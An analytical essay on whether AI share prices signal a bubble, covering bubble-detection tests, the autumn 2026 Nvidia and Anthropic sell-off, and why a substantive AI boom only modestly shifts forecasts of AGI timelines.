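*AI's $1.5T Question* offers a more measured reply, from an author who has tracked the gap between spending and revenue since 2023. He considers Anthropic's growth to a reported run rate of $60 billion extraordinary. He also sees a clearer path to repaying the investment, because developers now pay for AI that writes code. But he still thinks the present level of spending will be justified only by another advance as important as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

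## What share prices can and cannot show

Every time investors buy or sell AI shares, they take a view on whether AI revenue will repay the investment. A share price is therefore partly a forecast of a company's earnings, but it also depends on what buyers think later buyers will pay. Economists separate the two:

> price = fundamental value + bubble component

A share's fundamental value is what the company's future payments to shareholders are worth today. The bubble component is anything buyers pay above that because they hope to resell at a higher price. Stock exchanges publish only the total price, so an analyst has to estimate the fundamental value to work out the bubble component, and that estimate requires a model of the company's future.

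The simplest model assumes that dividends grow at a constant rate for ever:

> fundamental value = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a share costs $100 and will pay a dividend of $1 next year, and investors require a return of 8%. If dividends grow by 7% a year, the share is worth $100 and there is no bubble. If they grow by 6%, it is worth $50 and half the price is a bubble. At 5%, it is worth $33. Nobody knows how fast dividends will grow over the coming decades, so two careful analysts can easily differ by a percentage point.

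Inferring the growth rate from the share price doesn't help detect a bubble, because the price may already contain one. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as circular, because a test for a bubble requires the fundamental value, but nobody can infer that value from the price without knowing whether there is a bubble.

### Valuation ratios

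Many investors compare prices with earnings instead of using a full model. The forward price-earnings ratio divides the share price by the earnings per share that analysts expect over the next year. The Shiller ratio, or CAPE, divides the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings per share over the past ten years. The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not* compares the first half of 2026 with the dot-com peak.

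| Measure | Dot-com peak | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies | 44 | 38 to 40 |
| Forward price-earnings ratio of technology shares | About 50 | About 30 |
| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500's value | About 27% | 36% to 40% |

The CAPE had been higher only once in 155 years, while the forward ratio was well below the level of 50 that Azhar's dashboard labels frothy. The two ratios can diverge when earnings have grown quickly. If a company earned an average of $1 a share over the past decade and will earn $3 next year, a price of $60 is 60 times its past earnings but only 20 times its expected earnings. The lower ratio is the better guide if the $3 lasts, and the higher one is better if the $3 came from a temporary boom.

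John Higgins of the research firm Capital Economics distinguishes a bubble in share prices from a bubble in the earnings behind them. Chipmakers are the obvious candidates for an earnings bubble, because their sales can stay high while their customers overbuild. Their price-earnings ratios would then look most reassuring shortly before earnings fell.

### Testing for explosive growth

The economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed a test for bubbles that does not require valuing a company. It relies on the fact that a bubble has to grow by larger and larger amounts. Someone who pays $10 more than a share's fundamental value receives no dividends on the extra $10, so she will pay it only if she expects the extra to be worth more next year. Next year's buyer needs an increase on that larger amount, and so on. In the simplest model without a bubble, the price follows a random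 walk, in which the size of the next change does not depend on how high the price already is.

The test has four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the price over a run of months and estimate how each month's change depends on the level the month before:

> change in log price = a + b × last month's log price + effect of recent changes + error

2. Divide b by its margin of error. If b is zero, the series is a random walk. If b is above zero, the price rises faster the higher it gets, which statisticians call explosive.

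3. Repeat this for every run of months above a minimum length, and keep the largest result. In a sample of 611 months, the minimum is about 50.

4. Simulate thousands of random walks and find the threshold that only 5% of them exceed. A result above the threshold counts as evidence of a bubble, which begins in the month when the statistic first crosses the line and ends when it drops back.

Central banks use the method to monitor markets, including house prices. But it can only show that a price grew explosively. To call the growth a bubble, an analyst must also assume that fundamental value never grows that way.

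### A rise and fall without a bubble

In 2009 the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed that a technological revolution can make share prices soar and then fall even if every investor is rational. A new technology is at first a small part of the economy, so investors can offset the risk of its failure with other holdings and will accept a modest return. Good news about the technology raises prices, but it also makes the whole economy more likely to depend on the technology, so that any disappointment would hurt everyone at once. Investors can no longer spread that risk, so they require a higher return and pay less for the shares.

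In the $1 dividend example with growth of 5%, a rise in the required return from 8% to 10% cuts the fair price from $33 to $20, a fall of 40%. In the model, this fall happens as a technological revolution succeeds. It looks like a burst bubble only in hindsight, because investors could not know in advance which technologies would spread.

Uncertainty about growth can also raise a share's fair price, as Pástor and Veronesi had argued earlier about the Nasdaq. If dividends are equally likely to grow by 3% or by 7%, the share is worth either $20 or $100, or $60 on average. If growth of 5% were certain, it would be worth only $33. If investors then learn that growth will be 3%, the price falls from $60 to $20, even though no one made a mistake.

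Chen and colleagues apply this kind of argument to the test itself. In their model, a technology raises dividend growth for some years, by an amount that increases and then shrinks. The share price includes the discounted value of all the future extra growth. Before the extra growth starts, this discounted value rises by a constant percentage each year simply because the growth is getting closer. The model's bubble component is expected to rise at the same rate. Once dividends catch up, the ratio of price to dividends falls, so a chart of the ratio looks like a bubble and a crash.

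They then simulated markets of this kind without bubbles. A test that should raise a false alarm in 5% of samples did so in 93% when they used log prices with the trend removed, and in 100% when they used the price-dividend ratio. These rates depend on the size of the simulated technology shock. In another simulation using the price-dividend ratio, the test raised false alarms in only 10.4% of samples, or 29.0% if investors had to learn about the technology over time. The test can therefore fail badly in a technology boom, but the high figures are not its usual error rate.

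### The dot-com and AI results

To correct the test, Chen and colleagues estimated how the Nasdaq Composite had moved, in a quieter period, with three measures of technology: investment in information technology, patents, and productivity. They used that relationship to predict the index during the boom, then tested the gap between its actual and predicted levels. This gap is Wang and Chen's residual exuberance.

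| Test on the Nasdaq | Result | 10% threshold | 5% threshold | Explosive episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1975 to 2005 | 2.199 | 1.915 | 2.175 | May 1996; November 1999 to March 2000 |
| Adjusted, 1975 to 2005 | 1.952 | 1.918 | 2.175 | December 1999 to March 2000 |
| Standard, 1975 to 2025 | 2.199 | 1.996 | 2.239 | November 1999 to March 2000 |
| Adjusted, 2006 to 2025 | −0.275 | 1.810 | 2.046 | None |

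The adjusted dot-com result only just passes the looser threshold. It disappears if the quieter period ends in 1988 or 1992 instead of 1990, or if the technology measures are lagged by three or six months. Even if the result is correct, the signal came in the last four months of a run-up that had lasted years, too late to warn most investors.

The AI result is more stable. Chen and colleagues varied the quieter period in 121 ways and never got a signal for 2020 to 2025, though one version with nine measures instead of three exceeded the 10% threshold. But the standard test found no explosive behavior in the Nasdaq in those years either, so the adjustment had no AI signal to remove from the index.

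Chen and colleagues also warn that a boom can inflate the technology measures. High share prices make it cheaper for companies to raise money, and they spend some of it on computers and research. If a bubble raises prices by 10% and the extra spending raises the predicted price by 6%, the test measures a gap of only 4%. A bubble that still shows up after the adjustment is therefore probably at least as large as it looks, but finding none does not rule one out.

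This weakness matters more for AI than for the dot-com years. A 20% rise in IT investment raises the predicted price by about 9% in the dot-com estimate and by 48% in the AI estimate, so heavy spending on data-centre computers makes high share prices look justified whether or not customers pay for the computing. From 2020 to 2025 the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below the prediction. Leaving out IT investment still produced no signal, which is some reassurance, but patents and productivity can respond to a boom too.

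### Explosive prices in single shares

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, appear to reach the opposite result. They tested the daily share prices of twelve large technology and chip companies with a method that allows for changes in volatility, because a volatile period can look like explosive growth. For 2022 to 2026, they found explosive prices in six: Nvidia, Alphabet, the chipmakers TSMC, Broadcom and Micron, and the software company Palantir. An older test without the volatility correction flagged eleven of the twelve.

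About one in ten ordinary series would cross the test's threshold, so one false alarm among twelve shares would be normal. Six crossed it, which is far more than that, but these shares tend to rise together and so are not six separate pieces of evidence. Most companies' estimates are also too imprecise to exclude a random walk over the whole period, and only Micron's clearly excludes one.

The two papers agree about the index. Sarkar and Wells also found no explosive growth in the Nasdaq from 2020 to 2026, though steep rises in a few shares can go undetected in an index of thousands of companies. The papers partly agree about single shares. When Chen and colleagues ran the standard test on seven of the largest technology companies, it flagged Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia.

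Sarkar and Wells use only share prices, while Chen and colleagues also account for fundamentals by subtracting the effect of each company's revenue and research spending per share. After that adjustment, the signals for Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia disappear, Tesla's remains, and one appears for Apple. Nvidia's share price therefore did grow explosively, but so did its sales. Whether the price was too high depends on how long those sales last, which neither test can measure.

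Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's explosive episode from January to about August 2024 and link its start and end to the company's earnings reports. That timing fits an explanation based on fundamentals at least as well as one based on speculation. The episode also did not end in a crash. The shares reached $147 that November, up from about $18 in January 2023, and were still setting records in October 2026.

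### How often steep rises end in crashes

In a 2019 study, Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You looked for American industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases between 1926 and 2014. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40% or more at some point in the following two years.

That makes a crash about as likely as not after a steep rise, and far more likely than in ordinary times. The probability increases with the size of the rise, reaching about 80% when an industry has beaten the market by 150 percentage points. Yet average returns after these run-ups were not unusually low, because the industries that did not crash often kept rising, and an investor who sold every time would have missed those gains.

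Greenwood and colleagues also found that a crash was more likely when volatility was high, companies were issuing many new shares and the price rise had been accelerating. The record share offerings of 2026 therefore make a crash somewhat more likely. But the study predicts falls in price, and it did not examine whether the industries' products worked.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Nvidia's shares hit a record on 6 October 2026 and had lost 47.5% by 20 November, falling 14% on the last day alone. Over the same weeks, the Nasdaq fell 17.9% and the S&P 500 fell 11.6%, according to Bomey (2026) in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. By Greenwood and colleagues' 40% standard, Nvidia had crashed but the wider technology market had not.

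On 17 November Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier. It also forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Its share price can fall despite such growth because the price depends on growth many years ahead. In the constant-growth formula, the price falls by about 47.5% if the gap between required return and growth widens from 2 percentage points to 3.8. The forecast implies that quarterly growth will slow from 20% to about 12%. Customers had also placed many of the orders behind the record revenue before the sell-off began.

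Too many things happened in those six weeks for anyone to treat the fall as a judgement on AI:

- Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November over an undisclosed relationship. The board said that it did not intend to reinstate him, but he was back in the job by early December.
- Investors came to expect further rises in interest rates. If the gap between required return and growth is 2 points, a rise of half a point in the required return cuts the fair price by 20%. If the gap is 5 points, the cut is only 9%, so higher rates hit fast-growing companies hardest.
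- In the US midterm elections, voters backed moratoriums on new data centres and Democrats made strong gains. Politicians of both parties were also considering tighter controls on chip exports.
- Reports emerged that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was examining Nvidia's accounting, and investors worried about circular financing.

The timing helps a little to separate these causes. Gupta's *Nvidia stock crash* reports that Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than 30% since the news about Huang broke in early November. That is well short of the full 47.5% fall, so the shares must already have been below their peak before the news, by as much as a quarter. Huang's conduct also does not easily explain the losses at other chipmakers, such as the falls of 12% to 14% at AMD, Micron and Broadcom on 20 November. Interest rates, politics and doubts about AI spending could all have moved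 the whole group, and share prices alone cannot show how much each contributed.

Anthropic went public in the middle of this, selling shares at $83. They reached $115.10 on the first day of trading, 19 November, and closed at $88.91 the next day. They briefly dropped below $83 the following week, but by 1 December they were back up to $110.76, The Business Times reported. In less than two weeks, the price fell by more than 25% from its high and then rose by about 33%, although the quarter had not ended and investors had no new quarterly accounts to react to.

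Nvidia's shares also recovered, and by 1 December they were about 34% below their record. The S&P 500 was then trading at about 17 times expected earnings, its lowest ratio since 2023. On 4 December Nvidia's shares fell another 7.8%, and the company missed the deadline for its quarterly report, citing weaknesses in its internal controls over financial reporting. It was also re-examining some shipments in Taiwan and the accounting for them, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Until Nvidia files the report, the $115.8 billion revenue figure is less certain than usual.

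Other AI shares fell on the same day after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets for the fourth quarter. The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that Oracle fell by 9.5%, to its lowest price in more than three years, and that the data-centre companies CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren fell by over 11%. Anthropic rose by 4.1%. An index of chip shares fell by 6.4% but was still up 32% for the year.

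### What a crash reveals about a technology

Investors distinguished between AI companies in December. The shares that fell furthest on 4 December were mostly those of suppliers of computing power, which need customers such as OpenAI to keep paying. These differences are more useful than the level of an index because they show which businesses investors think are exposed, and an analyst can check those companies' contracts and debts.

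The reason for a fall in share prices is also more informative than its size. If Nvidia's shares had dropped because customers found that its chips did not work, that discovery would have been strong evidence about the technology, and the price would have added almost nothing. A report that OpenAI is missing its targets is some evidence about whether customers will pay, but its revenue figures will be better evidence when they are published. None of the news that Bomey and The Business Times connect with the sell-off was about what AI systems can do.

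A crash by itself is therefore almost no evidence about whether the technology is substantive, because it is about as likely either way. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the dot-com peak while its sales kept growing. A crash is better evidence that shares were overpriced, since overpriced shares are more likely to fall, but it is still weak evidence when interest rates and politics have changed at the same time. A recovery is equally weak evidence that the earlier price was right. Nvidia's shares gained about 26% between 20 November and 1 December, but its fundamental value is very unlikely to have risen that much in six trading days.

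A crash could still slow the technology's progress, even if research had been going well, because lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money. Companies that depend on investors as heavily as OpenAI does might then have to cut back. That had not happened in early December, when Amazon was seeking to raise $13 billion from investors and the data-centre company Hut 8 had just signed a $7.2 billion lease with a developer of AI models.

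## Why a substantive boom does not by itself support short AGI timelines

Share prices are a poor guide to what AI can do. The evidence on capability, use and revenue is much better, and most of it fits a substantive boom. It is tempting to conclude that AGI must be near as well. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI does useful work, and its capability, use and revenue are all growing fast.
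2. Optimists predicted this, while many sceptics expected AI to disappoint.
3. The optimists therefore understand AI better.
4. The optimists also expect AGI within a few years.
5. AGI is therefore probably near.

The first two premises are largely true. The third is flawed because the optimists did not all predict the same thing. Someone who expected AI to become as important as electricity and someone who expected AGI by 2030 would both have predicted large revenues by 2026. Those revenues are evidence against the view that AI is a fad, but they don't help us choose between the two optimistic views.

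Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known defenders of the comparison between AI and electricity, and they expect AI's effects to unfold over decades. A guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, says that only people in Silicon Valley could mistake this view for scepticism. They too can cite the boom as support for their view.

Some forecasts have underestimated AI progress, which is a good reason to take forecasts of fast progress seriously. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that in 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said no language model would ever learn from text that pushing a table also moves the object on top of it. GPT-4 soon answered such questions easily. The article's author, who takes short timelines seriously, was also too cautious. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath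 by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best model had nearly reached the maximum score by September 2026. But test results revealed these errors, and anyone who already knows those results learns little more about AGI from the size of the boom.

### How far the boom should move a forecast

Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 4. She assumes that a substantive boom was certain if AGI is that near, since developers would need a lot of money and would have useful products to sell along the way. She also thinks a boom was 70% likely even if AGI is much further off. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, so after seeing the boom her odds are:

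> 0.25 × 1.43 ≈ 0.36, or a 26% chance

Her forecast rises by only six percentage points, but the result depends almost entirely on the 70%.

| Chance of a substantive boom if AGI is not near | Likelihood ratio | A 20% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 26% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 25% | 4 | 50% |
| 10% | 10 | 71% |

Nobody can measure how likely an AI boom of this size would be if AGI were still decades away. Someone who expected AI to earn little until it could do nearly everything should have thought such a boom unlikely, and for that person it is strong evidence for short timelines. A high probability seems easier to defend. AI developers already have large revenues from systems that still cannot do most jobs, so a boom of this size clearly does not require AGI, but that doesn't prove that systems this useful could stay short of AGI for decades.

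A more detailed observation, such as the rate of revenue growth, can be more informative than the fact that there is a boom. Suppose the forecaster had given growth as fast as what occurred a 40% chance if AGI is near and a 15% chance if it is not. That growth would be about 2.7 times as likely if AGI is near, so seeing it would raise her forecast from 20% to 40%. Either way, she should make the adjustment only once. If she arrived at 20% in 2026, she already knew about the boom and should not raise her forecast for it again.

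### Extrapolating revenue

80,000 Hours also offers a more direct argument that doesn't depend on who was right before. The leading developers' combined revenue is about $100 billion a year at recent rates, and it has more than tripled every year for over four years. If it keeps tripling each year, it will reach $10 trillion around the end of 2030, just under a tenth of today's world GDP. 80,000 Hours reasons that AI earning that much could probably do most remote work.

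The date depends heavily on the growth rate. Revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold in 2026 up to September, and at the 2026 rate it would reach $10 trillion in under three years. But if Anthropic's sales stay at their October level, its fourth-quarter revenue will be only 19% above the third quarter's. Growth of 19% a quarter doubles revenue each year, and if the whole industry grew at that pace, its revenue would not reach $10 trillion until 2033. 80,000 Hours also calls the $10 trillion figure an order-of-magnitude guess.

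A bigger problem is that revenue can grow a hundredfold only if AI learns to do much more of the work people pay for. Anyone who extrapolates the revenue therefore assumes the progress they are trying to predict. 80,000 Hours accepts that revenue growth would slow if capabilities stopped improving.

### Electricity was transformative too

A general-purpose technology spreads through most of the economy and changes how other things are made. Electricity and the internet both did this without being intelligent. We should expect any such technology to see rising use in nearly every industry, so rising use of AI can't show that it is becoming generally intelligent.

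The economic historian Paul David (1990) used the dynamo, which generates electricity, to explain why computers had not yet made the economy much more productive. In 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors made up less than 5% of factories' mechanical power capacity. Both shares took roughly another two decades to reach 50%.

Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, explains why factories took so long to benefit from electricity. At first their owners replaced the central power source with an electric one and gained almost nothing. The gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor. They could then remove the heavy overhead shafts that had carried power across the building, put up lighter single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*,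 puts the delay at nearly half a century from the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s.

The best reply is that AI might invent things itself, which electricity could not. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity until everyone had one, and then its contribution to growth ended. The dynamo led to further improvements across the economy for much longer, and the microscope helped people make new discoveries. If AI works like a microscope, it could speed up its own development as well as other research, and the comparison with electricity would understate what comes next. This is a serious argument, but sales to ordinary businesses can't support it. The support has to come from what AI contributes to research, which the paper treats as an open question.

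### When computing power cannot keep growing so fast

The computing used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of it about three times as effective. Neither trend can continue indefinitely. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. Once that share doubles, further growth will depend on how fast TSMC can build factories, which need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

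In a pessimistic case, chip production grows by 20% a year from 2029 and each year's chips are 30% better. The computing power available for AI then grows 1.56-fold a year (1.2 × 1.3), compared with about threefold now, so growth that now takes two years would take about five. Electricity is another limit. AI chips may use 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would need 40%. Progress in algorithms also requires more and more researchers, because the easier discoveries come first. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, but no industry can keep hiring at that rate for long.

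An example with invented figures shows how this changes an AGI forecast. Suppose AGI will arrive when developers have some unknown amount of computing power, between one and 100,000 times what they have now. That range contains five tenfold increases. If AGI is equally likely to arrive during any of them, each increase has a 20% chance of bringing AGI.

| Period | Yearly growth in computing | Growth over four years | Chance that AGI arrives in the period |
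|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2030 | 3-fold | 81-fold | 38% |
| 2031 to 2034, no slowdown | 3-fold | 81-fold | 38% |
| 2031 to 2034, with slowdown | 1.56-fold | 6-fold | 15% |

The slowdown lowers the chance of AGI in later years without raising the chance before 2030, so a larger share of the total probability falls before 2030. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, its chance of arriving in the next four years is 62% without a slowdown and 25% with one. A forecaster who expects a slowdown should therefore lengthen her timeline considerably if 2030 passes without AGI.

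80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion and expects the turning point between 2028 and 2032. It gives very rough odds of 40% that AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, 30% that it arrives later but before 2036, and 30% for everything else. The author admits that these numbers can move by 25 points depending on the day. Any forecast based on computing power also needs an estimate of how much would be enough for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* objects that forecasts based on the human brain's computing capacity assume, without demonstrating, that matching that capacity would produce AGI.

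Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, avoid that assumption by forecasting METR's time horizon instead of AGI. In their model, developers use some of their computing for training and some for experiments that lead to better algorithms. If computing grows more slowly, both kinds of progress slow down:

> future horizon growth = future computing growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past computing growth)

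All four growth rates are logarithmic. If the growth rate of computing halves, a horizon that had been doubling every seven months then doubles every fourteen months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but were trained with different amounts of computing. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with computing in a nearly straight line, although it levelled off a little for the largest models. They do not consider this result decisive. Using OpenAI's projections, in which the growth of computing slows after about 2028, they found that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years, because the 80% horizon is further behind and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

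Those dates already look too late. METR reported a 50% horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and a month of work, about 167 hours, is only 3.4 doublings longer. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, the 50% horizon would reach a month around mid-2027, before the projected slowdown. The 80% horizon was about three hours in September 2026 and would reach a month in autumn 2028.

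But part of this acceleration may be a one-off. In 2024 reinforcement learning used only a tiny share of training computing, so developers could increase it much faster than total training computing. It now takes up more than half, and 80,000 Hours expects it to grow only as fast as the total. 80,000 Hours responds that researchers have found a new source of progress every year or two, as they did with reasoning models when gains from larger models seemed to be slowing. It is reasonable to expect another while money and talent keep flowing in, but if that flow slowed, researchers could run fewer experiments to find it.

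*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that AI needs far more experience than people do to learn new skills, and that hopes for early AGI depend on making up the difference with ever more data and computing. If so, developers could not count on this approach once a slowdown made computing scarce, and would need methods that learn more efficiently.

### Work that nobody can grade quickly

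Time horizons, most benchmarks and reinforcement learning rely mainly on tasks that a computer can check. 80,000 Hours thinks the strongest case against AGI by 2030 is that AI could become superhuman at these tasks but remain poor at long, vaguely defined work that depends on a lot of context.

Most professional jobs contain plenty of that work. If a software engineer spends half her time writing code and AI makes that half ten times faster, she finishes the same work in 55% of the time (50% + 5%), so her output rises only 1.8-fold. In this scenario, AI automates the checkable tasks, revenue stops growing, cheaper open-weight models catch up with the leaders, and a substantive boom ends without AGI.

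There are good replies. METR found similar rates of progress on the messier and cleaner tasks in its collection. AI can also grade some work that has no answer key, because judging a business strategy, for example, is easier than devising a good one. Gradual gains in reliability at each step can also produce a sudden jump in how often a system completes long tasks. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a twenty-step task 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time.

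80,000 Hours also quotes Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds. In January 2026 he said that AI's work looked insightful for a few sentences but was garbage below that. In May he said that AI agents were doing in hours or days what people with master's degrees and doctorates in finance would usually do in weeks or months. These are one executive's impressions, but they changed sharply within months.

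These replies are better evidence that AI is improving than of how far it still has to go. In METR's November tests, models did badly at designing new evaluations, which suggests that AI is still well behind on messy work. If AI starts several years behind on such work and improves at the same rate, growth in computing could slow before it catches up.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" makes the best-known case that AI will change society slowly. The word "normal" causes confusion because they apply it even to "transformative, general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet" (quoted in irvingwb, 2025).

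The essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use those products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model speeds up only some stages. A company can deploy a product to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion is complete only when people have changed how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Narayanan notes in his slides on the essay that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even if AI doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would rise by at most 3.5%.

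Some more recent evidence supports them. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them about slow effects on jobs, citing ordinary GDP growth and American unemployment below 5%. arpitrage, in *AI*, describes a survey in which the share of finance firms investing in AI rose from 59% in 2025 to 82% in 2026, but firms in general thought they had gained more than they had. The survey attributes this gap to a delay before the benefits reach revenue, which would fit the history of electric factories, but the firms may instead have overestimated the benefits.

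Slow diffusion does not necessarily mean that AGI is far away. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. A developer could in principle build AGI while most offices were still learning to use earlier chatbots. Diffusion delays AGI only if developers need something from it, such as revenue or experience of how AI performs in real work. According to Jotwell, which publishes legal scholars' reviews, Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI climbs a "ladder of generality", and that much more innovation and diffusion must happen before it could reach AGI.

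AI developers can answer that they are the most eager users of their own systems, and that they don't have to wait for hospitals or courts to change before using AI in their research. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforce of each leading developer will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think limits outside the AI systems would still hold, because improving a model's design does not remove them. But in a footnote to their guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

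### How the boom could bring AGI closer

The boom can also help cause AGI, because customers' money pays for computing. Training models of the size 80,000 Hours expects around 2028 would cost about $10 billion, according to a projection by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Current revenue can cover that. A further hundredfold increase in scale would cost trillions of dollars, which companies could afford if AI revenue also reached trillions.

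High revenue could also ease the physical limits on chips and electricity. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the past five years, and could build much faster if its customers were earning trillions. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so data centres could pay two or three times the usual price for it. But new chip factories take years to build, so high revenue would more easily shorten a slowdown than prevent one.

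The likelihood ratio already accounts for this effect. It was calculated by treating a boom as certain if AGI was near, partly because developers need the money. Raising the forecast again because developers use revenue to buy chips would count the same fact twice.

AI that speeds up AI research could matter more. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says he now believes that AI will automate the whole research process, and that this would lead to a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". His role at Anthropic gives him a commercial interest in the idea, though he calls his view reluctant. 80,000 Hours thinks the feedback could compress three to five years of progress into less than one.

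Whitfill and colleagues' main forecast rules this out because it assumes that only computing limits research. In an appendix, they add labour as a second limit. If computing and labour matter equally, algorithmic progress depends on the square root of their product. Suppose both have been tripling every year and computing growth then falls to 1.56-fold a year. Research labour would have to grow 5.8-fold a year (9 ÷ 1.56) to keep algorithms improving at the old pace. No company could hire people that fast, but AI might supply the extra labour for a few years. However, if researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, extra labour without extra computing would achieve nothing.

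Progress could therefore be much faster than in the past if AI can replace researchers and computing is not the main constraint. Customers' spending cannot show whether either condition holds.

### What a crash would change

A crash in AI shares would not refute short AGI timelines, just as the boom does not establish them. Crashes often follow steep price rises, whatever the technology later achieves. If a crash before 2030 were 50% likely given that AGI is near and 60% likely given that it is not, the likelihood ratio would be 0.83, and a crash would lower a 20% probability that AGI is near to only 17%.

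The cause of a crash would be better evidence about AGI timelines than the crash itself. *'We could hit a wall'* (2026) quotes the computer scientist David Bader, who fears that several debt markets could suffer at once if AGI does not arrive when investors expect it. But if a crash followed two years of stalled progress, the stalled progress, rather than the fall in prices, would be the evidence for longer timelines.

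The effect on investment is more important. *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* argues that a lack of money could delay AGI even if current methods could produce it. In the earlier example, computing triples every year until 2030. If a crash held growth to 1.5-fold a year for two of those years, developers would have a quarter as much computing by the end of 2030 as they would have had otherwise, and the chance of AGI by then would fall from 38% to 26%. Much of the lost probability would move to later years. *Finance and AI Timelines* likewise expects a much slower route to AGI if developers have to pay for data centres out of their own growth instead of investors' money.

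In his 80,000 Hours article, Benjamin Todd agrees that a large and lasting cut in computing investment would slow AI a lot. But he says share prices could crash without investment falling much, because the big technology companies have other revenue that holds up well in a downturn. OpenAI has less protection because it depends much more on investors.

A crash could even help the developers that survived it. If the owners of chips and data centres went bankrupt, new owners could rent them out cheaply, as happened with optical fibre. Cheap computing would make up for some of the lost funding while those chips were still worth running. The longer delay would come from the factories, power stations and new chips that companies decided not to build.

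## Measurements that would bear on AGI timelines

Revenue and share prices could look much the same whether AGI is five years away or thirty. Better evidence would come from measurements that should differ between those two cases well before AGI arrives. The obvious one to start with is how much of AI research is automated, because that automation could by itself bring AGI closer.

### AI's share of AI research

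Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic uses internal records such as Slack messages to grade the work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

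Anthropic's own models did the rating, so outsiders can't rule out that the ratings were too high. Even if that 26% took no human time and everything else stayed the same, staff would finish the same work in 74% of the time, a speed-up of only 1.35-fold, assuming the index weights work by the hours it used to take. At 80%, the maximum speed-up would be fivefold. A share above half, rated by outsiders, would be evidence for short timelines, and so would any substantial work at AL5.

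OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help. Naam reads OpenAI's chart as showing that agents were slow to become reliable on longer tasks, which is another reason not to take the job title literally.

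### Is progress speeding up?

AI could do a lot of research without speeding up progress, for example if a shortage of computing power limits the number of experiments. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold for the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives its two conditions: progress must be, or be about to become, twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause of the speedup.

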